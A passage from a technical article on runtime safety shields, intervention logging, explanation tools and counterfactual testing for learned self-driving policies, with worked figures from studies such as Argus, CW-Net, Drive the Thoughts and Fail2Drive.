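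This recovery planner is not learned. It draws a smooth path to the next navigation point and uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to route around obstacles. It sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead.

Wang and colleagues also ran their system with the simulator's true positions instead of BEVFormer's estimates, which separates perception errors from other failures. The figures below are violations per kilometre on Bench2Drive for UniAD, one of the networks.

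| | UniAD alone | Argus with BEVFormer | Argus with true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| Stop-signal violations | 1.51 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Perfect perception removed the remaining stop-signal violations but only about a fifth of the remaining collisions. Most of those collisions must therefore have had other causes, such as wrong predictions, poor recovery manoeuvres or the behaviour of other drivers.

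The researchers claim a formal guarantee that the car is safe or returns to safety by the next frame, provided that perception and the model of vehicle motion are accurate. Collisions happened even with true positions, so the guarantee does not cover everything that happens in the simulator. The proof for the recovery planner covers only stalling and hitting whatever is ahead. It also assumes that switching controllers is enough to make the car safe, which is false in a dilemma state.

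The planner's settings are unrealistic for a road car too. They include a braking rate of 20 m/s², more than twice the 8 m/s² assumed for the car on the street. At 50 km/h, the formula then gives a target gap of about 14 m to a stationary obstacle, but the car on the street needs 14.8 m to stop.

Timing is another obstacle. Each check took about 0.37 seconds on the researchers' hardware, most of it spent running BEVFormer. Four checks in a row would take about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 m. The pedestrian on the street is 10 m away. In the researchers' example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Without the check, UniAD hit her at about 18 km/h, but with it the car stopped in time.

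*AutoAgent0* also uses separate perception, but part of its recovery planner is learned. When the verifier rejects all of the driving network's trajectories, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) uses the front-camera view to choose from 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left. Formulas turn the choice into trajectories, which the verifier checks before the car executes one. A poor choice therefore still has to pass the verifier, which may approve a bad trajectory if the detections are wrong.

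The parts were added one at a time to SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive. Without the recovery planner, the car braked whenever the verifier rejected every trajectory.

| Configuration | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With verifier and corrected detections | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planner as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
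| Full system with the simulator's true state | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Correcting the detections improved both measures, because the verifier missed fewer people and rejected fewer safe plans. The recovery planner completed more routes than braking but had nearly three times as many collisions. The version that only brakes is the better starting point for a dilemma rule.

The full system also had much more time to decide than a real car would. The simulator paused while the vision-language model answered a recovery request, which typically took about 4.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel 58 m in that time. The researchers acknowledge that their safety gains do not show that the system would protect a car during such a delay, and that a real car would need separate low-level safety control.

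The results also suggest that the verifier may be less effective when it shares perception with the driving network. The verifier took its detections from an adapted version of BridgeDrive, another driving network. With UniAD and SparseDriveV2, which have their own perception, the system cut failed routes by 54 and 55 per cent. With BridgeDrive itself, it cut them by only 35 per cent, from 15.0 to 9.7 per cent of routes. Shared perception errors would produce a smaller reduction like this, but BridgeDrive was also the strongest of the three networks, so its remaining failures may have been harder to prevent.

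### Using the detector's probabilities

A detector usually gives a probability that a person is present, and a builder can set a threshold to turn it into a yes or no. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the shield treats a 49 per cent chance of a cyclist as an empty road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) introduced a probabilistic logic shield, which uses the probability without a threshold. Neural networks estimate the chance that each obstacle is present, and a logic program combines these estimates with rules such as "if there is an obstacle ahead and the car accelerates, it crashes with probability 0.9".

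The program calculates P(safe | s, a), the chance that action a in state s causes no crash. The shield then adjusts π(a | s), the probability with which the policy would choose that action:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

P_π(safe | s) is the average of P(safe | s, a) over all actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each one. Actions safer than this average become more likely, and the others less likely.

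Yang's article *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (AIhub, 2023) gives an example in which the detector puts the chance of an obstacle at 80 per cent ahead, 20 per cent on the left and 50 per cent on the right. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, and turning towards one with probability 0.4. The chance that accelerating is safe is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The average chance of safety over all five actions is 0.592.

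| Action | Policy's probability | Chance of no crash | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The overall chance of a crash falls from 41 to 24 per cent. But the car still accelerates about a quarter of the time, and turning right becomes the most likely action, despite its 20 per cent chance of a crash. The method lowers the risk but does not exclude any action that has some chance of being safe. It needs a policy that assigns probabilities to a set of actions, whereas many driving networks output a single trajectory.

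In a dilemma state where every action is certain to cause harm, P_π(safe | s) is zero and the formula divides by zero. Like the relative threshold, the formula also does not account for how serious each crash would be. If braking is certain to hit the pedestrian, a swerve with a 5 per cent chance of missing the cyclist receives all the probability. A builder should therefore use the detector's probabilities as inputs to the dilemma rule, which might, for example, exclude any swerve towards a place where the chance that a person is present is above 1 per cent.

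*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) points out another limitation. The logic program can look several steps ahead only if the designer writes future events into it, which can be cumbersome. Without those events, the program has the same weakness as the one-step check in the example of the car and the obstacle.

### What calibration the probabilities need

Yang and colleagues prove that the adjusted policy is always at least as safe as the original, but they measure safety by the shield's probabilities. If those are wrong, the adjustment can increase the danger. Suppose the policy brakes with probability 0.6 and swerves right with probability 0.4, and braking has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding harm. The detector misses the cyclist, so the shield gives the swerve a 98 per cent chance of avoiding harm when the true figure is 20 per cent. The adjustment raises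 the probability of swerving from 0.40 to 0.57, and the true chance of avoiding harm falls from 38 to 33 per cent.

The detector therefore needs to be calibrated, so that when it gives a 1 per cent chance of a person, a person is present about 1 per cent of the time. Calibration matters most near the rule's threshold. If the rule excludes swerves where that chance is above 1 per cent, mistaking 2 per cent for 0.5 can change what the car does, but mistaking 80 per cent for 60 cannot.

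A builder also has to check calibration separately for each type of road user and each kind of light and weather in which the rule will apply, because a detector can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in each condition. Suppose that when a detector reports an 80 per cent chance that a person is present, one is there 90 per cent of the time in daylight and 50 per cent of the time at dusk. If a quarter of these reports come at dusk, the average is 80 per cent, but the reported figure is too low in daylight and too high at dusk.

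The logic program also treats its basic facts as independent unless a rule connects them. If a camera and a radar each miss a person 1 per cent of the time, the program calculates a 0.01 per cent chance that both miss her. Heavy rain could impair both sensors and make the true figure much higher, so the designer has to include the weather as a common cause.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the single estimate of the state with a set of possible states. They use labelled examples to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the set includes one state with a cyclist on the right and one without, the shield rules out the swerve.

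The 99 per cent figure holds only if the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the scenes the car will meet. It is also an average over that distribution, so the method could miss the true state far more often in rare dilemmas. The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi, and it made unsafe states less likely than a shield that assumed perfect perception did.

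*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) also uses earlier observations to narrow down the possible states. For example, a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago is probably still behind the van. The method estimates a range for each perception error rate from labelled data, and its guarantee holds for a limited number of steps if the true rates lie within those ranges.

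Uncertain perception can leave a shield with no safe action even when every possible state has one. Suppose a lorry is following closely and the detector cannot determine whether there is a pedestrian ahead. If there is, only hard braking is safe. If there isn't, only keeping speed is safe, because hard braking may cause the lorry to hit the car. Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous control when the shield allows no action. That is reasonable for a slow-moving aircraft with a pilot, but a driverless car at 50 km/h has to apply its dilemma rule instead.

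## Reading what the shield's interventions say about the policy

A shield that can sense the road also records each time it replaces the policy's output. This record is useful evidence about the network, but the number of interventions is not enough to show whether the policy is sound or poor.

### Two policies behind the same shield

Suppose two cars drive down the two-way street with identical shields, whose dilemma rule is to brake fully and stay in lane. Policy A responds to cyclists, but removing the cyclist from the scene would never change policy B's output. When the pedestrian steps out, A proposes full braking in lane and the shield lets it through. B proposes a swerve to the right, into the cyclist, and the shield replaces it with full braking in lane. Both cars brake along the same line and reach the pedestrian at the same speed, so a passenger or bystander would notice no difference.

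The intervention log does distinguish the cars, because it has one entry for B and none for A. But the entry shows only that B's proposal broke the rule. The cause could be a missed cyclist, a misjudged gap or a tendency to steer away from obstacles, and each needs a different repair. A could also produce an entry, for instance by proposing 90 per cent braking where the rule requires full braking.

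An empty log is even weaker evidence of why a policy proposed an action. On most trips the cyclist rides on the right, the lane ahead is clear, and both policies propose driving straight on, so B follows the rule only by coincidence. The log also stays empty when the shield fails to detect the cyclist, which is when B is most dangerous.

Interventions can still reveal a bad policy long before crashes do. Suppose policy B proposes steering into the cyclist in 10 of every 1,000 encounters and policy A never does. The shield's perception misses the cyclist in 1 per cent of encounters, whatever the policy proposes, so B hits a cyclist about once in 10,000 encounters. After 5,000 encounters, the log shows about 50 interventions for B and none for A, but there is a 61 per cent chance that B has not yet hit a cyclist.

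This comparison works only if both cars drive on similar streets with the same shield. A shield with wider safety margins overrides any policy more often, and a policy tested on empty roads has few chances to break a rule about cyclists.

### The car that stopped for the cyclist

Engineers encountered a real example of policy B on a test track. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), which researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built to show people what a learned planner is responding to. *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint in September 2026.

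CW-Net adds a layer to the middle of the planner. Earlier layers condense the scene into numbers with no obvious meaning, and the new layer converts them into probabilities for concepts that people recognise, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The final stage uses the new layer's output to score possible trajectories, while a screen shows the probabilities to the safety driver. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the layer on 130 million labelled scenes and designed the system to copy the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) puts the difference in driving performance between CW-Net and leading planners at less than 1 per cent. Tomov works for Motional and is one of the study's senior authors.

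Every decision CW-Net makes passes through its concept layer, so the researchers call its explanations causally faithful. Changing a concept's value can change the trajectory, which is a real advantage over a caption written after the decision. But a concept can affect the decision and still have the wrong name. The preprint reports a precision of only 23 per cent for the concepts, so about three in four of the concepts CW-Net reported were absent from the labelled scene.

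A classifier for a rare concept can easily have precision this low, even if it detects most cases. If a cyclist is close in one scene in 100, a classifier that detects 90 per cent of those scenes and raises a false alarm in 3 per cent of the others also has a precision of 23 per cent, so most of its reports are false alarms.

In the cyclist test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist, but the screen showed that the cyclist concept stayed below 1 per cent. After noticing this, the driver took more care around the cyclist.

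The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that later analysis found the cause. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive cyclists as input. The planner had planned trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and rule-based backup systems had overruled them, so every stop was an intervention even though it looked like competent driving.

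The low reading was weak evidence of the fault, because the preprint's cyclist concept scored close to zero on held-out data and would probably have stayed low near almost any cyclist. A planner that receives no cyclists would produce that result, but a badly trained concept could too. The reading gave people a reason to investigate, and they found the fault by working out which system had braked and what information the planner had received.

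In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there, and Tomov concludes that the planner was hallucinating one. Removing the cone did not confirm this explanation, but engineers could test it by setting the stopped-vehicle concept to zero and checking whether the planned stop disappears.

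The remaining road test, which involved parked cars, is weaker evidence for the method because it used a variant in which the concept layer ran alongside the planner without influencing its decisions.

The planner was not fully end-to-end, because it received a list of objects from a separate perception system instead of raw sensor data. That made the cyclist fault unusually easy to diagnose, since an engineer could check whether the list included cyclists. In a network that maps camera images directly to a trajectory, the same fault could be spread over millions of weights.

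The researchers also tested whether the explanations help people predict what the car will do. The preprint's online study had 120 participants. The Rundown describes two studies in the published version. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and the other analysed data from 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The explanations improved predictions, including in surprising situations. But the road recordings in the 99-person study came from a car driven by a person, and nobody has shown that the display prevents crashes.

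Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, according to the project page that The Rundown cites. The car on the street reaches the pedestrian in about 0.8 seconds, so a display like this is more useful for learning about a planner over many drives than for helping a driver intervene in a dilemma.

### Explaining the shield

Someone who asks why the car braked may only want to know why the shield blocked the swerve. Engineers can answer that exactly, because the shield follows a rule and a model that they wrote down. The answer may still be hard to read, since a shield computed from a model of the road is typically a huge table of the permitted actions in each state.

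Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace that table with small decision trees, which lead the reader to an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. They begin by sorting states into four categories:

- safe, where every action's risk is within the limit
- critical, where only some actions are within it
- dangerous, where no action is within it but nothing has gone wrong yet
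- unsafe, where the car has already broken the rule.

In their example, a car is 4 m from an obstacle and the operator asks why the car may not hold its speed. According to one tree, the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. According to another, only braking is safe below 5 m. If the operator asks for more, the program shows that holding speed would bring the car to within 2 m of the obstacle, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

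The trees are much smaller than the table. For a simulated three-lane motorway where the car could change speed, the table had 232,216 entries, while a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The tree that sorts states into categories had 57 nodes, and the trees that explain the permitted actions averaged about 45. Rieder and colleagues measured how understandable an explanation is by its size, and left a study with real users for later.

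A tree of this kind would explain the blocked swerve in the same way for any policy that proposed it. It might show that a cyclist was 1.5 m to the right and that the rule forbids steering towards a person. The explanation would be the same whether or not the network had detected the cyclist, because Rieder and colleagues build the tree from the shield's model without examining the network.

In dangerous states, their shield permits only the lowest-risk action. Like the relative threshold, this rules out nothing in a dilemma where every action is certain to cause harm, so the tree has no choice to explain. A shield with a ranked rulebook could give a better explanation by naming the highest-ranked rule that separated the chosen manoeuvre from the next best one. With the bollards, for example, it would report that the car swerved because avoiding a person ranks above avoiding property damage.

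### Comparing stated reasons with the planned path

Some driving networks produce explanations of their own. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 takes in video and writes a short text about what the car should do and why, then outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. A monitor can compare the text with the trajectory. If the text is "slow down for the cyclist" but the trajectory keeps the car at the same speed, at least one of them is wrong.

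In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. They first judged the texts without looking at the trajectories. A text passed if its claims about the scene were accurate, its manoeuvre was safe and its reasoning made sense. Fifty failed, 43 of them at least partly because the images did not support a claim about the scene. One text described a vehicle as directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the texts about following another vehicle, 40 of 52 passed, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lane and 3 of 8 about yielding. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving.

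They then compared the 100 texts that passed with their trajectories:

| Trajectory | Pairs | Unsafe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the stated manoeuvre | 74 | 2 |
| Does not carry it out | 26 | 7 |

A mismatch was therefore a useful warning sign. Detecting one automatically is difficult, partly because following a bend can look like changing lane if the monitor has only coordinates. Yu and colleagues used language models to judge each pair and scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed mismatches and false alarms. Adding the trajectory's position relative to the lane raised the score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the language model, but false alarms were still common.

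A match between the text and the trajectory is much weaker evidence about the network's reasons. Policy B might slow down because of a red light while its text gives the cyclist as the reason, and the monitor would detect no mismatch. It would also detect none if the text was "keep lane", the car kept its lane, and the cyclist had affected neither output. The researchers also removed the unreliable texts by hand, which nobody can do while the car is driving, so a monitor on the road would sometimes compare a trajectory with a false description of the scene.

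Builders have to test each network separately to see whether its text influences its trajectory at all. VLADriveBench, a study cited by Yu and colleagues, altered the reasoning of several networks in simulation. It found that the text affected Alpamayo 1.5's actions but was only a by-product in ORION. Yu and colleagues also cite Foutter and colleagues, who found that further reinforcement learning often improved the trajectories of Alpamayo models while their reasoning stayed the same or got worse. A builder who relies on such a monitor should therefore repeat the test after each round of training.

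### Whether a bound is enough

A builder has good reasons to be satisfied with a shield and leave the network unexplained. The shield's proof covers any policy, so it still holds after the network is retrained, whereas an interpretation of the old network may not apply to the new one. The evidence for the shield is also easier to check. CW-Net's concepts were often wrong and a third of Alpamayo's texts failed inspection, but an engineer can read a rule such as "do not steer towards a person" and verify the code that enforces it. On the test track, the planner had no information about cyclists, and the car still stopped every time.

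Bounding an unexplained planner also lets engineers learn from it on real roads. *Lab2Car* describes a wrapper that converts any planner's rough trajectory into a safe, comfortable one that the car can follow. Motional's engineers used it to run a learned planner and a conventional one in Las Vegas, and the CW-Net planner also ran with this wrapper. If the engineers had needed to explain each network fully first, they might never have collected the data that revealed its faults.

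The same test track shows why one might want reasons. The backup systems stopped the car because they had a rule about collisions. But a considerate driver also leaves a cyclist plenty of room when overtaking and waits behind one before turning across the cycle lane. If the shield has no rules for either, a planner that ignores cyclists will get both wrong without triggering an intervention.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts about decisions like overtaking cyclists. They start from the principle that a vehicle's behaviour should align with human reasons, meaning the values, intentions and expectations that justify an action. For collisions, it is fair to apply this principle to the whole car, which did respond to the cyclist by stopping. But the policy alone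 decides the overtaking distance, so there the principle has to be applied to the policy.

The hidden fault can also reappear in situations the shield has a rule for. If the shield's perception misses the cyclist, policy A can still avoid a collision, but nothing is left to stop B from causing one. The two cars may look identical for thousands of trips before this happens.

After a crash, investigators have to decide whether the cause was a rare coincidence or a fault in every car with the same network, and what repair would prevent another crash. They can't answer these questions from the shield's proof, because a forbidden collision means that one of the proof's assumptions failed or that someone built the shield incorrectly. A court deciding whether the company was careless may also want to know whether its engineers could have discovered that the policy had relied on the shield around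 cyclists for months. Tomov suggests that explanation tools could become a requirement as regulators ask for more transparency, though his company has an interest in that outcome.

The bound supports the claim that the car will not execute a forbidden action while the shield's assumptions hold. Justifying putting the car on the road also requires evidence about behaviour that no rule covers and encounters that the shield misperceives. A builder can look for faults in both without a complete interpretation of the network. In the cyclist test, a record of which system had braked, together with the planner's rejected trajectories, would have exposed the problem without any concept layer.

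### What to log

A count of interventions is too little for diagnosis. For each one, the builder should store the rejected proposal, the rule it broke and the state as the shield perceived it. A few additions make the entry much more useful:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Rejected proposal and any alternatives the policy offered | What would the car have done without the shield? |
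| Rule broken, and by how much | Was it a slight excess or a swerve at a person? |
| Perceived positions, speeds, object types and probabilities | Was the shield right to intervene? |
| The policy's own object detections, if it produces any | Had the network detected the person? |
| Executed action and the policy's next proposals | Did the policy correct itself? |
| Raw sensor data from a few seconds before and after | Can engineers reproduce the proposal? |

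Suppose the log contains B's swerve towards the cyclist. An engineer first compares the perceived state with the camera images. If there was no cyclist, the shield made the mistake, and the entry should not count against the policy.

If there was a cyclist, the engineer checks the network's own list of detections. If the cyclist is on the list, the engineer can rule out the simplest explanation, that nothing in the network registered the cyclist. If the cyclist is not on the list, a perception fault is more likely but not proven, because the planning layers may use information that never reaches the list.

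The policy's proposals after the intervention also help show whether the fault persists. If the policy proposes the swerve once and then braking ten times in a row, the swerve may have been a momentary error, but if it keeps proposing the swerve while the shield brakes, the fault is more persistent. This evidence is indirect, because the braking has changed the scene that the policy is responding to.

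The builder should also log proposals that the shield accepts. A trajectory of 64 points, each with a position and a heading stored as three four-byte numbers, takes up 768 bytes. At ten proposals a second, that is about 28 MB an hour, so the builder can keep them all. Camera recordings are far larger, so the builder may keep only those from around interventions and from a random sample of other moments. People can then search the sample for cyclists the shield missed, since an intervention log doesn't record those encounters.

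Accepted proposals can reveal a fault before any intervention. If A's planned paths pass cyclists at 1.2 m on average and B's pass them at whatever distance the lane leaves, the difference will show up in ordinary traffic. After retraining, a drop in interventions may mean that the policy now responds to cyclists, or that it has learned to stay just inside the shield's limits. In the second case, many accepted paths will lie very close to those limits.

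Engineers can also feed the stored sensor data back into the network to reproduce the moment before an intervention. If they can remove the cyclist from the recording convincingly, they can test whether the proposed swerve depended on the cyclist.

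## Testing a rule with scenarios that differ in one fact

Counterfactual tests, such as running the network with and without the cyclist, can show whether the car's behaviour depends on the facts in its dilemma rule. Testers cannot learn this from recordings of ordinary drives, even if the car obeyed the rule in all of them.

### Why obedience in recorded drives proves little

A policy trained to copy drivers learns to rely on whatever in its input best predicts their actions, even if that is not what caused them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network whose camera image includes the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, and its output closely matches the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has started to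 brake, so the network does not brake for a pedestrian. The same network drives well when trained with the dashboard masked.

In an experiment in a realistic driving game, a network that received the car's recent path predicted actions in unseen recordings better than one that did not. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) attributes a common form of this failure to networks copying the previous action. A network can score well this way because a driver's steering usually changes little from one moment to the next.

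On the two-way street, drivers may often brake for a pedestrian just after the car ahead has braked. A policy could learn to respond to the brake lights alone. It would then obey the rule in every recording with a braking car ahead but violate it when there is a pedestrian and no car ahead.

Current networks show signs of a similar problem. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased a pedestrian from real camera images and compared the plans of six released driving policies with and without her. Erasing her changed a common score, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, by at most 7 cm, so that score barely indicates whether a policy responds to her.

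In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within 1 m of her. The plan made with her in view moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9 per cent). Some policies still had few collisions. DiffusionDrive planned to drive only half as far as the human driver did. At 8 m/s, its plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6 per cent of cases when she was visible and 9.2 per cent when she was not.

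These plans covered 2.5 seconds and no car carried them out, so a policy that would have braked later gets no credit. The recorded car was also stationary in most scenes, but the researchers gave the networks a speed of 4 or 8 m/s. For networks that receive several successive images, that speed may have conflicted with the images.

### Building and running the pairs

The builder first writes down the rule's condition and the action it requires, then lists facts to change. For the ranked rulebook on the two-way street, the list might begin like this:

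| Fact changed | Required in first version | Required in second version |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 10 m ahead: present or absent | Brake fully in lane | Drive on |
| Oncoming lane beyond the plastic bollards: occupied or empty | Brake fully in lane | Swerve through the bollards |
| Pedestrian's coat: light or dark | Brake fully in lane | Brake fully in lane |
| Pedestrian's age: 30 or 70 | Brake fully in lane | Brake fully in lane |

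When the changed fact is part of the rule's condition, the car passes a pair only if it acts correctly in both scenarios. A car that brakes fully beside every parked van would obey the rule in every scene with a pedestrian, but it would fail every pair in the first row.

Choosing facts that the rule must ignore takes care. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible objects in a scene into three groups. An active object affects what the car is doing now, a dormant one could start to affect it within half a second, and a distractor does neither. A person standing at the kerb is dormant, and removing her might rightly change the car's speed. A distractor, such as a van parked well away from the car's path, is therefore a better choice. The sorting is error-prone. When a language model drafted it for 3,189 scenes, human reviewers had to correct 46 per cent of them.

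Testing a network requires running it, not just asking it what it would do. Among 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found no correlation between answering questions about causes correctly and planning the right path for a changed scene. Most models either overreacted to the change or kept their original path.

The builder should run each version of the scenario twice, once with the shield on to test the car, and once with the shield's corrections logged but not applied to test the network alone. In the second run, policy A would still brake when the pedestrian steps out, but policy B, which ignores cyclists, would swerve towards the cyclist. The car's position differs between the two runs after the first correction the shield would have made, so the builder can't compare later log entries directly.

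Both settings need the same simulator, software and random numbers, which the study of the guard on TransFuser v6 did not ensure.

The dilemma rule has no input for age or clothing, but either could change what the shielded car does. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports significant bias in eight pedestrian detectors, especially for children. If the shield relies on such a detector, a person's age can affect whether the shield applies the rule.

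### Two hundred pairs and one coat

Suppose a builder runs 200 pairs of scenarios with the shield on. The pairs cover different streets, speeds and weather, but the two scenarios in each pair differ only in the pedestrian's coat. The rule is to brake fully and stay in lane.

| | Obeyed with dark coat | Broken with dark coat |
|---|---|---|
| **Obeyed with light coat** | 180 | 14 |
| **Broken with light coat** | 2 | 4 |

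The car obeyed the rule in 194 of the 200 scenes with a light coat (97 per cent) and 182 of those with a dark coat (91 per cent). To check whether chance could explain the gap, the builder can use the exact McNemar test, which considers only the 16 pairs whose two results differ. If the coat made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, is

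p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.004

There are 1, 16 and 120 ways for none, one or two of the 16 pairs to fall on the smaller side. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the color of the coat, which the rule must ignore, affects whether the car obeys it. The shield's detector is the first possible cause to check. The builder can look at whether it reported the pedestrian in the 14 scenes where the car failed only with the dark coat.

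Treating the results as 400 unrelated scenes would give a larger p-value, about 0.012, because it ignores that scenes hard in one version tend to be hard in the other.

The p-value doesn't measure how large the effect is. A split of 14 to 2 among 2,000 pairs would give the same p, but compliance would differ by only 0.6 percentage points instead of 6. Equal compliance rates can also hide an effect. If the 16 pairs had split 8 to 8, compliance would be 94 per cent with either coat, even though the result changed in 16 pairs. Running identical scenes twice shows how many such changes come from randomness in the simulator or the policy. If identical runs always agree, even one changed pair shows that the coat mattered in that scene.

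A small test can easily miss an effect. Five differing pairs that all go the same way give p = 0.06, so the builder needs at least six to get below the usual limit of 0.05. Testing many facts makes false alarms more likely. With 20 facts that should be irrelevant and a limit of 0.05, the builder can expect about one false alarm even if none of the facts affects the result. A simple correction divides the limit by 20, giving 0.0025, and the coat's p-value of 0.004 would then not be significant. It would be significant if the builder had planned in advance to test only the coat. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful if most of the 14 failures come from one street.

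### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), the benchmark used to test that guard, applies paired testing to whole drives. Its 100 pairs of routes, built in the CARLA simulator, cover 17 classes of scenario. According to *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that use language, both routes in a pair have the same road geometry, starting points, traffic conditions and driving goal.

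Seven learned driving models each drove the routes three times. Their success rates were on average 15 percentage points lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones, an average relative drop of 22.8 per cent. The success rate of one planner, SimLingo, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent, a drop of 24.3 points, or 30.6 per cent in relative terms.

In eight of the classes, both routes have the same kind of hazard, but with a different appearance or layout. In the other nine, the changed route has something the familiar one lacks. The losses below are averages for the four strongest models on a measure that combines success rate and driving score.

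| Change between the routes | Classes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle to steer round has a new appearance or layout | 3 | 33.6% |
| A reason to slow down or give way looks different | 5 | 7.2% |
| Something harmless appears | 5 | 4.4% |
| A new hazard appears, such as a blocked road | 4 | 53.6% |

The largest loss is the hardest to interpret because it comes from comparing a route with a hazard to one without it. In one class, a wall blocks the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, and every model's score fell from nearly 100 to zero. This shows that the models can't handle the wall, but not how much the picture contributed to the failure.

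The roadworks scenes change less at a time and are more informative. PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives the true position of every object, scored 100 on the standard roadworks. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the road, the planner scored zero. It had learned to steer round cones, which had always accompanied the obstruction in training.

Scores can also misrepresent a change in behaviour. When the researchers partly covered stop signs, SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6 to 33 per cent of scenarios. SimLingo still detected the signs but stopped further from the line, which the simulator penalised. Conversely, SimLingo and PlanT kept high scores when harmless objects appeared, but drove about 10 per cent slower. A builder should therefore compare the two trajectories in each pair as well as the scores.

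Fail2Drive can't test a dilemma rule in its current form. It checked that each scenario was solvable by using a rule-based driver that receives the simulator's true state, and this driver succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the changed routes. A dilemma scene instead needs a search confirming that no available manoeuvre avoids harm. It also needs a different measure of success, because every run ends in a collision. A separate program can work out what the rulebook requires in each scene and compare that with what the car did.

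The benchmark's 100 pairs also leave only about six per class. The class with the wall has only five pairs, too few for the exact test to reach significance at the 0.05 level if each pair counts once. Repeated runs help measure randomness, but they don't add new scenes.

### Judging responsibility for a crash

Investigators can apply the same idea to a single crash. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) examines a simulated crash in which a car hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road was slippery, and a parked truck blocked the view.

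For each moment before the crash, they calculated three probabilities of hitting the pedestrian. P_min is the lowest that any reasonable policy could achieve, P_max is the highest, and P is the probability under the car's actual policy. From these they derived two measures:

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope shows how much the driving could affect the outcome. The quotient runs from 0, for the most careful driving, to 1, for driving that makes the collision as likely as possible. A high quotient means that the car behaved much like one built to hit the pedestrian, not that the network contains an intention.

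Along the path to the crash, the quotient averaged 0.73 and the scope 0.18. The researchers required a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of at least 0.5 to treat the crash as evidence of intentional behaviour, so the result was inconclusive. They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Over the original crash and 20 variations, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50, which met both requirements. Two other policies, which were hard to distinguish from the first in the original crash, ended with quotients of 0.53 and 0.14.

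In a dilemma, investigators would have to define the event carefully. If the car will hit somebody whatever it does, P_min and P_max for "the car hits somebody" are both 1, so the scope is zero and the quotient is undefined. For "the car hits the cyclist", the scope can be large, and policy B would have a high quotient without the shield, while the same car with the shield working would have a low one. Investigators should calculate both quotients, because the first describes the network and the second describes the car.

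The verdict depends on which facts the investigators vary and by how much. In the study, the scope barely reached its threshold, and a different range of road conditions could have kept it below. The method also needs an accurate model of the street and a policy that assigns an action to each modelled state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network would first have to be translated into that form.

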